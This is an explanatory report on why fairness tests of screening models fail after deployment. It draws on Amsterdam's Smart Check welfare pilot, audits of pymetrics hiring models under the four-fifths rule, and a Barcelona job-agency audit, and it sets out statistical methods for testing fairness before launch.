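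The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants. In most of Lighthouse Reports' comparisons, the disadvantaged group was the opposite of the one in the first test. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it barely changed the chance that an investigation would find something.

The sources disagree about whether the pilot allowed the model and caseworkers to be compared on the same applications. According to the Pulitzer Center, a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer make that comparison. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any claim that the model did better or worse than caseworkers rests on comparing different periods.

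### Why the gap may have reversed

Neither the city nor Lighthouse Reports established a cause. Several things changed between the tests on earlier applications and the pilot, and each could have affected the result.

#### Different applicants

The earlier applications came from eleven months and the pilot's from a few months in spring and summer, so the mix of applicants may well have differed. A change in the proportion of Dutch to non-Dutch applicants could not have caused the reversal by itself, because the city calculated the false positive share separately within each group. But a change within the groups could have caused it. If more of the Dutch applicants in the pilot had features that raised their risk scores, such as several addresses on file, their false positive share would have risen even with the same model and cut-off.

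The model may have been more vulnerable to such a change because the reweighting relied on how nationality and the other features were correlated in past investigations. In the Boston intensive care units, an adjustment that worked for one set of patients widened the gap among another. The same could have happened in Amsterdam, but this remains a hypothesis because Lighthouse Reports' analysis doesn't compare the features of the two sets of applicants.

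#### Different base rates

The algebra suggests that a lower base rate among live applicants is a weak explanation for the pilot's gap against Dutch applicants, even though the false positive share rises when the base rate falls. Suppose the reweighted model had an equal false positive share of 15% in both groups, at the base rates of 47% and 60% calculated above. Its false positive rates would then be 0.15/0.53 = 28.3% for Dutch applicants and 0.15/0.40 = 37.5% for non-Dutch applicants. If those rates held but both base rates fell to 7%, the shares would be 26% and 35%, a gap against non-Dutch applicants, which is the opposite of what the pilot found.

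Changes in base rates alone could have produced the pilot's result only if the rate had fallen much more among Dutch applicants than among the others. If the Dutch rate fell to 35% and the non-Dutch rate stayed at 60%, the shares would be 18% and 15%. But if the non-Dutch rate were below about 25%, even a Dutch rate of zero would not be low enough.

The earlier applications may instead have had low base rates already, in which case a further change would hardly have affected the share. For example, a fall in one group's base rate from 7% to 3% multiplies its false positive share by 0.97/0.93, an increase of about 4%. These calculations assume fixed false positive rates, so they don't rule out a change in base rates combined with a change in the kinds of people applying.

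#### The cut-off

In the pilot, the model produced many more false positives for each false negative than before. Lighthouse Reports takes this as a sign that the cut-off was too low. The training data probably explain why. Suppose that half the training cases were investigation-worthy, and that a score of 0.56 correctly indicated a 56% chance among them. If only 7% of live applicants were investigation-worthy, and applicants with each outcome had the same mix of features as in training, an applicant with that score would have only about a 9% chance of being investigation-worthy, but the city would still have investigated them.

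A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations, but the direction of the bias is harder to explain this way. Unless the city changed the cut-off between the two tests, it can't by itself account for the different results. It could have contributed if live applicants generally scored higher or lower than earlier ones, because it would then have fallen at a different point in each group's range of scores.

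#### The verdicts of city staff

A flag counted as a mistake only if city staff decided that the application had not needed investigating. The people wrongly flagged in the pilot were disproportionately Dutch nationals and women, as were those wrongly flagged by caseworkers. One possible reason is the way staff reached their decisions. For example, suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 Dutch applicants and 100 of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, and 50 of those flagged in each group have a real problem. If staff find a problem in 50 of the Dutch cases and 60 of the non-Dutch ones, they record 5% of Dutch applicants and 4% of non-Dutch applicants as wrongly flagged. The recorded rate is then 25% higher for Dutch applicants, although the model treated the groups equally.

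Staff also gave the verdicts in the pre-pilot, so this can explain the reversal only if they judged differently in the pilot. They might have, because a verdict in the pilot could lead to a home visit or a refused benefit, while in the pre-pilot it affected nobody. The city instructed and trained employees not to trust the model too much, but that doesn't show that the training worked.

The near-equal result before the pilot may have been less reliable than it looked. According to Lighthouse Reports, experts in the pre-pilot re-examined applications that the model had flagged. A reweighted model would flag some people the original had not, and the city may have had no expert verdict on them.

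#### Small numbers

The pilot's 1,600 applications are a small sample for comparing mistakes between groups. Suppose that half came from women and half from men. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 30% and 36.6%, the probability would be about one in 200. Both cases fit the description "22% more often", so the ratio alone doesn't show how strong the evidence is.

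Chance is a less convincing explanation for a reversal across most of the groups, especially since the earlier gap between men and women was in the opposite direction. But the groups overlap. For example, most people with a non-Western nationality are also non-Dutch, so the results for those two groups are almost a single piece of evidence.

When the city reran the analysis for the journalists, it could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports considers the results substantively the same and saw no sign that anyone had altered them.

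Base rates and the cut-off seem to be the weakest explanations for the direction of the gap, although a low cut-off probably explains much of the rise in investigations. The gap could still come from a different mix of applicants, different verdicts, chance, or some combination of these. The case shows that a model can nearly meet a fairness criterion on one set of applications and miss it on the next, but it isn't evidence that a demographic shift caused the failure.

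### The decision to stop

Early in November 2023, de Zwart formally advised the city to end the project. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The council agreed on 17 April 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

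The city's evaluation was more favourable to the model than the journalists'. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, Smart Check seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim of fewer false positives is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse Reports' finding of more investigations with almost the same success rate, which would mean more false positives. The city had required that the model not discriminate unintentionally, and both accounts agree on the deciding point, that after the pilot nobody could say with confidence that it met this condition.

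Some of the team thought this was a reason to continue. De Koning wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, which would at least have helped with the small numbers. But by then each month of testing meant investigating people flagged by a model that might be biased against them.

When the city stopped the pilot, applicants were again screened by caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that the city had gone back to a biased process without deciding what to do about the bias. In response to the same point, Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the council had always called the existing process discriminatory.

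In the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter drafted in 2024, Groot Wassink described a planned pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by a suspicion. Its purpose was to find out whether bias affected whom staff investigated. Random checks would also let the city estimate each group's base rate among ordinary applicants, which it could not do from past investigations of people already under suspicion.

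## Hiring tools that passed the four-fifths test

Amsterdam could test its model on people who had applied to the same office a year or two earlier, but a company that builds hiring models for other employers has to test each one before it knows who will apply. pymetrics, which screened job applicants with online games, required every model to reach an impact ratio of at least 0.8 before launch. One team of researchers checked that test, and another studied what happened to about 3.4 million real applicants.

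### The test before launch

An employer that hired pymetrics chose 50 to 100 of its best performers in a role and had them play 12 short games that measured traits such as appetite for risk. pymetrics trained a model to distinguish these employees' play from that of other people in its database, and the model gave high scores to applicants who played like the employees. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the company tested each model on a "bias group" of past players who had volunteered their sex and race. This group usually had more than 10,000 members, with equal shares from each protected group.

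The impact ratio depends on the cut-off, so pymetrics calculated it at the 50th and 70th percentiles of the scores, the usual boundaries for "recommended" and "highly recommended". If the ratio fell below 0.8 at either cut-off, a data scientist had to change the model and test it again. The company said it launched no model that failed this test.

Wilson and three colleagues at Northeastern University audited this process in the summer of 2020. pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and four pymetrics employees are among the paper's eight authors, but the auditors kept control of the methods and results. They found that the code calculated the ratios correctly for men, women and five racial and ethnic categories, and that the models did not use demographic data as inputs. They also tried and failed to get a biased model past the test by feeding the system manipulated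 employee data. The software did not stop data scientists from skipping the test, but each model needed a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second person's review.

The auditors and the company had agreed on a narrow scope, so the auditors did not question the use of the four-fifths rule or check combinations of race and sex, such as Black women. They also could not tell directly whether the bias group resembled the people who would apply for a given job. The company's figures showed that its players came from 191 countries and that it had built models for 16 of the 23 major occupational groups. A database this varied can still be a poor match for the applicants to one bank or one warehouse.

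pymetrics had an answer to this concern. It said that it retested launched models on the people who had actually applied, and that it withdrew and replaced any model that failed. Wilson and colleagues thought this a reasonable safeguard, but whether it worked was also outside the scope of their audit.

### The results after launch

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained pymetrics' records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. They counted an applicant as selected if the applicant's score was above 0.5, the cut-off that pymetrics recommended to them and used in its own publications. The data agreement let pymetrics review the paper and remove confidential information, but not block or rewrite it.

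The researchers first pooled all the positions, then tested each position where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. A position showed adverse impact on a group if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Impact ratio, pooled (calculated) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
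| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 75 (8.5%) | 136 (17.6%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| The same, corrected for multiple tests | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to the positions in the row above | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The pooled ratios pass comfortably. Researchers at pymetrics had also published their own pooled results and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. But the EEOC guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that a vendor's results should be assessed the same way. When assessed by job, more than a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact on Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position.

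#### How solid the count is

Hundreds of significance tests will produce some positive results by chance. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction in the table keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to at most 5%, or about four of the 82. It does not account for the choice of comparison group. At each position, the researchers compared a group with whichever group had done best there, and picking the highest of several rates tends to exaggerate the gap. If this explained most of the 82 positions, Hispanic applicants should have had a similar total, since they were almost as numerous as Black applicants, but they had six.

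The gaps were also large. If Black applicants to the 82 positions had been recommended at the best group's rate, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have succeeded. The average gap was therefore 29 percentage points, five times the pooled gap between Black and White applicants. Even if the best group's selection rate had been 100%, a gap of that size would mean an impact ratio of 0.71, well below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

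The flagged positions had an average of 488 applications from Black applicants, while the other tested positions had at most 166. More applicants make it easier to establish that a gap is real, so some of the smaller positions may have had gaps just as large that did not reach statistical significance.

Sixty per cent of applicants had no recorded race, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask for it. More than half of the positions had too little data to run the test for Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect that complete records would reveal more affected positions and people. The totals would probably rise, but the percentages could rise or fall, because applicants who report their race, and employers who allow the question, may not be typical.

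When the researchers compared combinations of race and sex, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact. Part of the increase from 26% may come from comparing more groups, which tends to raise the highest selection rate.

The study had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so it cannot show that the models were wrong about them or that an equally useful model with smaller gaps existed. Under US law, adverse impact can justify an investigation but does not by itself make a practice illegal.

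### What pooling hides

Suppose two jobs each attract 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B.

| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50, against B |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.50, against A |
| Both jobs pooled | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. The tool badly fails the four-fifths test for each job, but its result is perfect when the two jobs are pooled.

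Pooling can hide a gap even when every job favors the same group. Suppose the selection rates for job 1 are 80% for group A and 60% for group B, and the rates for job 2 are 40% and 30%. The impact ratio is 0.75 for both jobs, and both favor group A. Suppose also that 100 people from A apply for job 1 and 300 for job 2, while 300 people from B apply for job 1 and 100 for job 2. The pooled totals are then 200 of 400 people selected from A and 210 of 400 from B. Group B appears to do slightly better because most of its members applied for the job that was easier to get.

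In the pymetrics data, only four positions showed adverse impact on White applicants after correction, so gaps in that direction seem to have been rare. Much of the masking probably came from averaging severe gaps at some positions with small or no gaps at many others. But other positions must also have offset some of the gaps. If Black applicants to the 82 flagged positions had succeeded at the best group's rate, the pooled selection rate for Black applicants would have risen from 52.5% to about 60%, above the White rate of 58.3%. So at the other positions, Black applicants either did relatively well or more often applied where the model recommended most people. The published totals do not separate these possibilities.

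Pooling can also produce false alarms. Suppose job 1 selects 80% of both groups and job 2 selects 40% of both. If 300 people from group A apply for job 1 and 100 for job 2, and group B again does the reverse, the pooled rates are 70% and 50%. The ratio is 0.71, although neither job favours either group. A vendor's pooled ratio may therefore be misleading about the fairness of its models in either direction. Even so, New York City's guidance for its audit law appears to merge data from different employers.

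Testing each position separately better answers the question in the guidelines, but the samples are smaller. Impact ratios also compare groups, so they can't show how often the same person is rejected for every job. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them. If the decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 0.02%. After allowing for differences in rejection rates between positions, Bommasani and colleagues still found more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce. The ten-application figure comes from only 522 people, but the excess appeared at every number of applications the researchers examined.

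### Why a model could pass and then fail

Bommasani and colleagues do not isolate a cause, and they did not match each position to its model's pre-launch test result. Some of the failing models may never have undergone the standard test, since pymetrics sometimes customised its process. The 2020 audit included one client project because the client had asked for extensive changes to the adverse impact testing. The audit also covered the company's practice in one summer, while the applicant records begin in 2018.

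#### Group shares

The artificial makeup of the bias group cannot by itself explain the failures of models that did pass. Its protected groups are equal in size, unlike those among real applicants, but at a fixed cut-off a group's selection rate does not depend on its share of the applicants. Equal shares help in a test because they ensure that each group has enough people to measure its rate precisely.

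So either the cut-off was different or the applicants differed from past players of the same race.

#### The cut-off

pymetrics tested models at percentiles, while the later study used a score of 0.5. If the score is a probability, 0.5 could fall at almost any percentile, depending on the model. Suppose the scores in two groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and group B's average is lower by 0.15 standard deviations. With equal numbers in each group, the impact ratio is 0.89 at the 50th percentile and 0.84 at the 70th, so the model passes. At the 90th percentile it is 0.77, and the model would fail.

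The change in cut-off is unlikely to explain the large gaps. On average, 58% of applicants met the cut-off of 0.5, so it was more lenient than either percentile, and a lenient cut-off usually brings the ratio closer to 1. It could still have been strict for some positions. But if the scores follow bell curves like these, a model that only just passed at both percentiles would have a gap of at most about 8 percentage points at any cut-off, compared with the 29 points found at the flagged positions. Scores with a different distribution could behave differently. Bommasani and colleagues also describe the score in one place as a percentile. If it was, the cut-off may hardly have changed.

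#### The people within each group

The remaining explanation is that applicants differed from past players of the same race, which seems the most likely cause for models that passed the standard test. The bias group combined people who had applied for many kinds of jobs, while each position drew applicants through its own advertisements and recruiters. Suppose a firm's White applicants are mostly recent graduates and its Black applicants are mostly mid-career workers from another trade. If the graduates play the games more like the firm's best employees do, the model will favour the White applicants. The test could miss this if the White and Black players in the bias group include a similar mix of graduates and mid-career workers.

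A single test before launch also had to cover every use of a model, which could involve several different applicant pools. The records contain 1,746 positions but only 555 models, so each model served about three positions on average, and some served more than one employer.

Pymetrics also used the bias group both to search for a fair model and to test the final one. This may have introduced error, because among many candidate models, some will pass partly by luck. But with roughly 2,000 players in each racial group, chance typically moves the ratio by only 0.03 or 0.04. That could lift a true ratio of 0.78 above the 0.8 threshold, but it could not hide a gap of 29 points.

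The company's retests on real applicants should have caught some of these models. The auditors describe the retests as annual, so a failing model could have screened people for months before anyone checked it, and those people would still appear in the records. The retests also needed race data, which the company often lacked. Neither study reports how many models pymetrics withdrew.

### A rule of thumb used in advance

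The four-fifths rule was an odd choice for certifying a model before launch. It comes from guidelines that four federal agencies issued in 1978 to replace their conflicting advice on employment tests. Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the agencies wanted a practical way to decide which employers to examine more closely, and that the rule was never a legal definition of discrimination.

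#### What the rule means in law

Courts have generally not adopted the four-fifths rule as their test, and in 1988 the Supreme Court described it as no more than a rule of thumb. A person who sues over a hiring practice usually has to show a statistically significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business, but the person suing can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer equally well. A ratio below 0.8 can help show the initial disparity, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Courts have ruled for employers with ratios below 0.8, especially where numbers were small, and have refused to treat a ratio above 0.8 as a complete defence.

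The rule's official status has weakened further. The EEOC (2026) acknowledges that under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, it can issue binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. In its opinion of June 2026, the Justice Department called the guidelines unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The department reasoned that they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent, and so push employers towards decisions based on race.

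The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal was under White House review. The EEOC says rescission would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines. Rescission would also leave Title VII in place, although the Justice Department now reads that law's ban on disparate impact much more narrowly.

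#### Looking back and looking ahead

An agency or court applies the four-fifths ratio to what a practice did to real applicants, but a developer who uses it as a target before launch has to guess who the applicants will be. This is Raghavan and Kim's main objection, and it would apply whatever the rule's legal status. A model that passes in one place or year may not pass in another, so they conclude that no developer can certify that a model passes in general.

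A developer whose model selects too few people from one group could also game the target by adding well-qualified members of that group to the test data, which would raise the measured ratio without changing the model. Neither study found evidence that pymetrics did this. The company drew its bias groups semi-randomly from a pool of more than 600,000 people, matched for language and type of device.

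The result also depends on where the employer sets the cut-off. If an employer hires 2% of White applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75 and the process fails. If it hires 90% and 73%, the ratio is 0.81 and the process passes, although the gap is 17 percentage points instead of half a point. Raghavan and Kim doubt that the more selective process is the greater threat to equal opportunity.

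A developer can also choose a cut-off at which selection rates are equal, even though one group ranks higher among the people who pass. This matters if a recruiter works down the list from the top. Some pymetrics clients received three or five tiers of recommendation instead of a yes or no, so two applicants who both counted as selected in the study may have had quite different chances of an interview.

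Sometimes it isn't clear who counts as an applicant. Raghavan and Kim describe a tool that searches a recruitment platform for the ten best profiles for a job. Suppose it picks seven people from group A and three from group B, on a platform with 6,000 members from A and 4,000 from B. Group B's selection rate is 0.64 times group A's, so the tool fails the test. If the relevant pool is instead the people who work in the same industry, say 800 from A and 300 from B, then group A has the lower rate, at 0.875 times group B's, and the same ten recommendations pass.

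Raghavan and Kim object to treating a pass before launch as sufficient, but they still want to keep comparisons of selection rates. After launch there may be little else to compare, because an employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done. Selection rates also don't depend on records of past performance, so biased performance reviews cannot distort them. Pressure to equalise the rates can also lead a developer to look for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap.

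### Equal totals in Barcelona

A total can also hide gaps when people make most of the decisions. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. Its staff search the commercial platform TalentClue for candidates, review the results and send shortlists to employers. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

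Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked different when Galdón-Clavell separated the vacancies by salary and hours.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
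| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the agency shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men, a ratio just under 0.8.

The total also counts every hire equally, whether the job is part-time and badly paid or full-time and well paid. The average minimum salary was €1,147 lower for vacancies that staff matched to women than for those they matched to men, and women's average was lower in 15 of 20 sectors. The total is not very reliable, because the agency did not systematically collect employers' decisions after sending them a shortlist.

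Galdón-Clavell could not determine what caused the gaps. The data contained nothing about candidates' skills or experience, and 24% of records did not list the candidate's gender. TalentClue did not tell the agency or the audit team how it matches and ranks candidates, and staff kept no record of their search terms. The gaps could therefore have come from the candidates' backgrounds, the platform, the staff or a combination of them.

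People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the data contained practically none of them. They may not have registered, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. An audit that calculated impact ratios only for the age groups in the records would not have revealed their absence.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Galdón-Clavell suggests that more people were competing for each vacancy. If there were about as many men as women, the impact ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. If the ratio had stayed at 0.69, the fall in the overall rate alone would have cut the gap to about 3.3 points, so the rest of the narrowing reflects a change in women's chances relative to men's. An auditor using the four-fifths rule would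 have failed the agency in 2017 and passed it in 2022, although there is no documented attempt in between to make the process fairer.

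## Why tests before launch miss the divergence, and what improves them

In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell could examine five years of real shortlists, but a team testing a model before launch has only past cases to judge how the model will treat people who haven't applied yet. On those cases, the criterion the team wrote down may give the same results as the one it intended. The cases may also include too few people from the groups that matter, and the team may already have used them to adjust the model. Even a perfect test on past cases can't show who will apply next or whether the model will be right about them.

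### When two readings give the same result

Suppose an employer writes that "applicants from both groups must have an equal chance". One team member takes this to mean demographic parity and another equalized odds. As in an earlier example, 20% of the applicants in each group are suitable, and the model selects 80% of suitable applicants and 10% of unsuitable ones. The model meets both criteria, so the two colleagues have no reason to notice that they disagree, and more data from the same population would not reveal it.

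Amsterdam's choice between false positive shares and false positive rates could have gone unnoticed in the same way. If two groups have the same base rate, the ratio between their shares equals the ratio between their rates, so a test that limits this ratio has the same result with either measure.

A team can reveal such differences by reweighting the test data, which means giving some cases more weight and others less to imitate another population. To lower group B's base rate from 20% to 10%, the employer's team would count each suitable applicant in that group as 0.10/0.20 = 0.5 of a case and each unsuitable one as 0.90/0.80 = 1.125 cases. The reweighted data match the second year of the earlier example, when the impact ratio fell to 0.71 and equalized odds still held. The model now fails on impact ratio but passes on equalized odds, so the employer has to decide which one it meant by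 fairness.

The team can do the same for other details that the criterion leaves open. For example, the team can double the weight of recent immigrants if the criterion doesn't specify whether they count as a separate group, or repeat the test with a stricter cut-off if it doesn't specify how many people the employer will hire. If two readings of the criterion lead to different verdicts, somebody should choose one and write it down.

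Reweighting needs no new data, but it can't represent people who are missing from the test data, and large weights make the result depend on very few people. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test cases are recent immigrants, and the team wants to imitate a population in which they make up 40%. Each of the 20 must count as 20 cases. By a standard formula, the reweighted sample is about as informative as 120 equally weighted cases.

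Real populations also differ in ways that the weights don't account for. Taturyan and colleagues trained income models on data from California and tested them in 11 other states, where 68% to 95% of residents are White. If the states had differed only in racial makeup, each model's overall selection rate would have changed linearly with the White share, with a slope equal to the gap in selection rates between White and other residents. One model had an average gap of 4.0 percentage points but a fitted slope across the states of 21.7 points. Another had a gap of 12.2 points and a slope of 4.1. A team that reweighted the Californian data by race alone would have forecast the selection rates of both models poorly.

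### Too few people in each subgroup

Suppose a model's false positive rate is 10% in one group and 20% in another. How many people does a team need in order to notice? A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a test at the 5% significance level. The number of people without the outcome needed in each group is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

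where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%.

Suppose the second group makes up 3% of the test data, and 80% of its members don't have the outcome. Only 2.4% of the test cases are useful for measuring its false positive rate, so the team needs 196/0.024, or about 8,200 cases. That is more than twice the 3,400 investigations Amsterdam used to train its model. If the comparison group is so large that its rate is practically certain, 126 people from the second group are enough, but finding them still takes about 5,200 cases.

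Small gaps are much harder to detect. To tell 10% from 12%, the team would need about 3,800 people without the outcome in each group, which would take about 160,000 test cases if one group makes up 3% of the data.

A test with only 30 such people in each group would miss the gap between 10% and 20% about four times out of five. A team that treats "no significant difference" as a pass will therefore pass most models on their smallest groups, whether or not those models are fair. Even with 196 people in each group and a measured rate of 10% in both, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 6 percentage points.

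The number of possible subgroups adds to the problem. Two sexes, five racial and ethnic categories, four age bands, and yes-or-no records of disability and foreign birth define 160 combinations. If a model treats all of them equally, 160 tests at the 5% level will produce about eight false alarms. The simplest correction, dividing the 5% by 160, raises the requirement from 196 people to about 494, and the test data needed for a 3% subgroup to about 20,600 cases. Most of the 160 combinations would be much smaller than 3%.

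The easiest remedy is to collect extra cases from a small group instead of relying on a random sample of all applicants. This works because a group's error rates don't depend on its share of the population. To find 196 members of the group without the outcome, a team needs to sample about 245 people from that group, compared with 8,200 from all applicants. The 245 must be typical of the group's future applicants, which is harder to ensure than finding enough people. pymetrics had large, equal-sized groups of past players and still launched models that showed adverse impact on real applicants.

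A team can also run fewer tests by naming in advance the subgroups it has reason to worry about. This requires less data, but the team may overlook a group, as Amsterdam did with parents.

### Models that fit their own fairness test

A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training data that don't recur in new data. Overfitting usually makes a model look more accurate than it is, and can also make it look fairer.

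Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained models on different amounts of COMPAS data, with gender as the protected characteristic. They used ordinary training and three methods that add a penalty for unfairness. All four produced models that were less fair on new cases than on the training cases, especially when training data was limited. Some of the fairness methods slightly reduced this difference, but others increased it, in some cases to twice that of ordinary training. Training results can therefore be most misleading for a model deliberately trained to be fair.

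Laakom and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the expected difference. For demographic parity, the limit is larger when the model depends more heavily on its particular training cases. It is also proportional to

1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of training cases in the two groups. With 1,000 cases split equally, this comes to 0.004. If the split is 970 to 30, it comes to 0.032, so the limit is eight times as high if nothing else changes. This is a limit on the error and not a prediction, but it suggests that fairness results for small groups are the least likely to carry over.

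A team can overfit to its test data without ever training on it. Suppose the team tries 20 versions of a model, each with a true gap of 4 percentage points, and its measurements are typically off by about 3 points. If the errors are independent, there is a two-in-three chance that at least one version will appear to have a gap of less than half a point. The team would naturally choose that version, but the gap among future applicants would still be 4 points.

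Errors of this size are common. In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 cases from standard datasets. The measured fairness varied widely between samples, both when they trained a new model on each sample and when they kept the same model and only measured it again. For comparison, a model that selects half of each of two groups will show a gap of more than 6 points in roughly one in 20 samples of 1,000 people, even if the groups are equally large.

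To avoid this problem, a team can set aside some data that nobody uses for training or for choosing between versions. The experiments in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* used one set of data to choose cut-offs and another to measure the results. But splitting the data makes each set smaller, so subgroups are even harder to test. The final set also loses its value if the model fails the test and the team changes it and tries again on the same people. And since the data all come from the same population, a pass on fresh cases shows only that the model hasn't overfitted, not that it would pass after the population changes.

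### An unknown future population

A team that knew exactly who would apply next year could reweight its data to match, but usually it can at best give a range of possible applicant populations. Researchers have developed several ways to test or train a model for many such populations at once.

#### Shifty

Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) designed an algorithm called Shifty for populations in which some subgroups become more or less common. Users specify a fairness limit, a confidence level such as 95%, and either the expected share of each subgroup or a range for each share. Shifty splits the data into two parts and trains a candidate model on the first. It then reweights the second part to match the new population and estimates how unfair the model could be there, allowing for sampling error. If users gave ranges, Shifty searches them for the worst case. It returns the model only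 if this estimate is within the fairness limit, and otherwise reports "no solution found".

The earlier model that flags welfare applications had a false positive rate of 10% for residents born in the country, 5% for long-settled immigrants and 30% for recent arrivals. If recent arrivals make up a share s of the foreign-born applicants whose applications are in order, the gap between foreign-born and other residents is 25 × s − 5 percentage points. If the designers allow a gap of up to 5 points and expect s to be between 20% and 30%, the largest estimated gap is 2.5 points. Adding an allowance of, say, 3 points for sampling error brings the upper limit to 5.5 points, which is over the allowed gap, so Shifty rejects the model.

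In this example, the criterion compares foreign-born with native-born residents, but the share of recent arrivals in the population changes. Shifty is most useful in cases like this.

Two teams have tried to reproduce the original Shifty results. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, confirmed that Shifty reliably kept its fairness guarantee but could not confirm that it did so without losing accuracy. Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), in *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of “Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift”*, added a new dataset and a different type of model. According to the page for their code, *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Shifty never returned an unfair model and was only about 3% less accurate than other fairness methods. They did not find enough evidence that more training data stops Shifty from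 failing to return a solution.

Taturyan and colleagues compared Shifty with their own method and found that it performed much worse than in the reproductions. Its accuracy was close to 50% on COMPAS, about as good as tossing a coin, and up to 30 percentage points lower than with ordinary training on the old census dataset. At some fairness limits, it returned no model in as many as five of ten runs. These tests included limits as strict as half a percentage point, which may partly explain the difference from the reproductions. The groups whose shares changed were also the groups being compared, so the change that Shifty was designed to handle could not have widened the gap between them.

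#### Worst-case audits

An auditor can calculate the largest gap that the model could have in any population within a certain distance of the test data, instead of asking for a range of group shares. Ehyaei and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far people's features would have to move to turn one population into the other.

In the simplest version, each person's features can change by up to a fixed amount, say enough to move a score by 2 points. If 6% of the people without the outcome in group A score less than 2 points below the cut-off, group A's false positive rate could rise by 6 percentage points. If 4% of those in group B score less than 2 points above it, group B's rate could fall by 4 percentage points. A model with no gap in the test data could then have a gap of 10 percentage points. The audit is meant to find this worst case. A typical change would affect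 both groups in similar ways and do far less harm.

Ehyaei and colleagues more often limit the average movement across the population, which lets a small group change a lot. If a group makes up 3% of the population and 80% of its members don't have the outcome, the members without the outcome are 2.4% of the population. On the simplest distance measure, they can move an average of about 42 times the overall limit if nobody else moves.

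The worst-case measure is hard to compute because it has to cover infinitely many possible populations, and because a tiny change in a score can reverse a decision. Ehyaei and colleagues rewrite the problem in a form that a computer can solve, and they prove how results from a finite sample relate to the whole population. In their experiments on standard datasets, the worst-case measure was more stable than the ordinary fairness measures.

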